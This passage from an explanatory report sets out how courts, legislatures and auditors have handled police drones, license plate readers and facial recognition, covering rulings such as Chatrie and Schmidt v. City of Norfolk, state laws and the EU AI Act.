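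Another objection to warrants is that a detective investigating a shooting often starts with no suspect to name and may need the archive to find one.

The older aerial cases don't settle what modern drones may do, because in *Ciraolo* and *Riley* officers looked once, with the naked eye, and kept no searchable archive. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court found that pointing a thermal camera at a house from the street was a search, and San Francisco's drones record thermal video. In 2024 the Alaska Supreme Court held that the state's constitution requires officers to get a warrant before using a zoom lens to photograph the land around a home from a plane.

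A drone that watches the scene of a reported stabbing for 14 minutes is close to the helicopter in *Riley*, while an archive of thousands of flights that officers can search by clothing or plate is closer to Baltimore's program. But Baltimore's surveillance was on a far larger scale, with a picture every second, while Chula Vista's drones flew over the average resident's block about once every five days in the period *WIRED* studied. A resident who used the Baltimore ruling against a program like Chula Vista's would probably struggle to show that police had tracked most of anyone's movements.

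### Plate readers after *Chatrie*

Judges now disagree over whether police need a warrant to search plate-reader records. In Norfolk, Virginia, two drivers sued over the city's 176 Flock cameras, which had photographed one of their cars about 475 times and the other about 325 times in four and a half months. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. The judge explained that the cameras stood in only 75 clusters and that sightings were typically 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart. He compared the system to Baltimore's aerial pictures with each one covered by black paper that had 75 holes in it.

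The judge also accepted that a denser network could become unconstitutional, but said Norfolk's had not. A city that has won such a case can therefore lose a later one if it adds cameras, and the judge didn't specify how many would be too many.

Five months later the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* 6–3. Police had obtained about two hours of Google location data for a man suspected of robbing a credit union. Government lawyers argued that this was far less than the data in *Carpenter*, but the majority declined to limit protection to long periods of tracking, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the period was short, that the data centered on a public place and that the man had chosen to share his location.

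*Chatrie* soon affected a plate-reader case, though it did not itself concern license plates. In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, looked up Melisa Kyle's car in Flock's national database mainly because it had a California plate. He found about 50 sightings over a month in several states, stopped her and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Judge Sara Hill ruled the search unconstitutional in October and barred the evidence. Alaniz had typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, according to *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (Reason, 2026). "Traffic violation" could have passed an audit that checked only whether the log gave a specific reason.

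| Case | Records police used or kept | How often they show a person or car | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | Phone-tower records | 101 times a day | Yes |
| Baltimore, 2021 | Aerial pictures kept for 45 days | Every second in daylight, while outdoors | Yes |
| Norfolk, January 2026 | City plate scans kept for 21 days | 2 to 3 times a day | No |
| *Chatrie*, June 2026 | Two hours of phone location data | About every two minutes | Yes |
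| Kyle, October 2026 | A month of plate scans from several states | Just under twice a day | Yes |

Flock's cameras recorded Kyle's car no more often than they recorded the Norfolk drivers' cars, so the different results can't be due to the number of sightings. Hill, whose ruling doesn't bind other judges, could rely on *Chatrie*. She was also judging a search that a deputy had run, whereas Norfolk police had never looked up either driver.

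In November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to exclude plate-reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and wrote that Flock provides only a snapshot of a car on a public road. Hill had warned that plate readers could come to resemble a fleet of drones over a city, but Lewis answered that judges must decide on present facts, not on what Flock might be able to do later. Flock says Hill's decision goes against the great weight of legal authority and expects a higher court to overturn it.

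Most rulings still favor police. A California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's plate readers under the state constitution the day after Hill's ruling. But higher courts have yet to apply *Chatrie* to plate readers. The Norfolk drivers have appealed to the court that decided the Baltimore case. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a federal trial judge in the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult" before ruling for the government. On appeal, EFF and the ACLU have asked the judges to require a warrant (Crocker 2026, *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*). A separate lawsuit against Wichita relies on the Kansas Constitution (Harper 2026, *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning*).

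Until those appeals end, a department can reduce its legal risk by requiring a warrant to view several days of a car's history, with an exception for emergencies. Officers could still receive an alert when a stolen car passes a camera. The warrant application would also give auditors a statement of facts to compare with the case file. Experts told Smalley a warrant rule would make the technology much less valuable to police, so a department should count how many of its useful searches go back more than a few days.

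### What a court victory leaves out

Judges usually enforce the Fourth Amendment in criminal cases by excluding evidence. That helps a defendant such as Kyle, but not the innocent driver whom officers looked up and never charged. Even when a defendant wins the Fourth Amendment argument, judges may admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant that later proves faulty. NC Criminal Law expects the evidence against Okello Chatrie to be admitted for this reason.

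Drivers can sue instead, but they need to show that a practice harms them. The Norfolk drivers could challenge the photographing and storage of their plates but not searches, because police had never searched for them. Residents who don't know whether an officer has looked them up face the same obstacle, so access to search logs can decide whether a lawsuit is possible.

Few drone cases have reached the courts. Karp described two early ones, neither involving first-responder drones. The Michigan Supreme Court let Long Lake Township use drone photographs of a couple's property in a civil case because the rule against illegally obtained evidence did not apply to that case. The justices declined to decide whether the flight was an unreasonable search. In California, residents sued Sonoma County in June 2025 over code-enforcement drones that they say filmed fenced yards, pools and, through uncovered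 windows, the insides of homes. One plaintiff learned that a drone had photographed her outdoor bathtub. The county says it enforces its code lawfully with or without drones.

### Chula Vista's video and the right to see it

A resident can also sue for the records needed to judge a program. In 2021, Arturo Castañares, a newspaper publisher, asked Chula Vista for all the video its police drones recorded that March. The city released the other records he requested but withheld the video as investigative records, and a trial judge agreed.

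In *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023), the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision because police can send a drone to a call that involves no suspected crime. According to EFF, the judges' examples were a mountain lion in a neighborhood, a water leak and a stranded driver. Castañares's lawyer argued more broadly that police launch these drones before they know whether there is anything to investigate.

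The city now had to assess the footage flight by flight. In May 2025 the trial judge ordered the release of some videos. *LPSD Publisher Wins Lawsuit Over Police Drone Videos* (2025), published by Castañares's own newspaper, La Prensa San Diego, called this a first in the nation. That August the California Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to McNabb's *California Supreme Court Declines to Review Drone Footage Disclosure Case* (2025).

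Under the decision, police departments can still withhold investigative drone video, which gives them a reason to describe a flight as a criminal investigation. Auditors should therefore compare the label on withheld video with the original call. The decision also doesn't help once police have deleted the footage, which in San Francisco can happen before the flight appears in the public log. Police could fix this by publishing the log weekly or by keeping a random sample of footage for an auditor.

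### State laws

Legislators can set limits without waiting for a lawsuit. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 led Norfolk to keep plate scans for 21 days instead of 30 and to share them only with police in Virginia. The limit does not apply to copies that officers have already downloaded. New Hampshire generally requires police to erase plate scans within three minutes unless the scans lead to an arrest or similar action.

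Someone still has to check that police obey these laws. Illinois and Washington State already had limits on helping with immigration enforcement when federal border agencies gained access to license plate data there, and no one could act on that access until outsiders obtained records.

Some states restrict police drones more than the US Constitution clearly does. Minnesota generally requires a warrant, with exceptions such as emergencies that risk death or serious injury. Florida also broadly restricts police drones, but since 2021 it has let police use them to watch crowds of 50 or more people. Illinois loosened its law in 2023 to allow police drones over certain public events.

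A first-responder drone flight may fall under an emergency exception when someone reports a shooting, but not when a neighbor reports loud music. A council in a state with such exceptions should ask the city attorney which one covers each type of call on the department's list, and whether an unconfirmed gunshot alert is enough to count as an emergency.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some police uses of AI. Thomas (2024), in *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*, describes its limit on crime prediction as partial. The Act forbids systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban does not cover tools that forecast where crime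 will happen, and the Act does not apply to national security uses.

Because of the word "solely", a force could add an officer's judgment or a past arrest and argue that the ban no longer applies. It would be hard to decide whether the ban covers Roermond's scores, because Dutch police scored cars but used the scores to stop the people inside.

The Act also bans police from using AI to identify people by their faces in public in real time, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must first have passed a law allowing such use, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must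 stop and delete the data if refused. Project NOLA's face alerts in New Orleans had no such approval step.

The rules are looser when police search recorded video for a face. The Act treats systems that do this as high-risk instead of banning them, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for most high-risk systems to December 2027. A drone that streams faces to a live watch list could therefore fall under the ban, while a search of its stored video the next day would not.

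Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent ban. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found the force's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force's rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watch list and where to scan. The court did not ban the technology, and police continued using it under revised rules. In June 2024, a coalition of 17 civil society groups called for a ban on biometric surveillance and predictive policing. The government instead opened a consultation in December 2025 on a legal framework for police facial recognition, and it is developing its national crime-prediction map.

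### Choosing a tool for a finding

| Tool | Speed | Independence from police | Access to records | Power to stop a use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Months to write, but police took about three years to accept many of New York's from 2022 | High for an inspector general, low for an internal audit | Often a legal right, though New York police supplied only some flight records | None |
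| Contract | Fast at renewal, slower before it | Council or comptroller decides, often on police advice | Whatever the contract promises | Ends one supplier's service |
| Lawsuit | 14 months for the main Baltimore ruling, four years for some Chula Vista video | High | A judge can order disclosure, but mainly on the issues in the case | Can forbid a practice, usually after it has begun |
| Law or ban | Months or years to pass | Elected officials decide, and police can lobby them | Can require police to publish or hand over records | Highest, except where the law makes exceptions |

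The best remedy depends on the fault. If a plate reader misreads too many plates, the city can withhold payment under a contract that sets an error limit, without a constitutional case. If officers search for their former partners, the department can cut off their access the same day and send the log to prosecutors, whereas penalizing the supplier would do little. A practice that harms people across many cities, such as sharing scans with agencies that state law excludes, calls for a state regulator who can inspect every department's logs.

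Before an audit begins, a council can also set a consequence for failing to cooperate with it. An ordinance could suspend drone flights, except in life-threatening emergencies, if police have not delivered complete flight records by a fixed date. Under such a rule, New York police would have had to either produce the flight records their inspector general never received or ground most of their drones.
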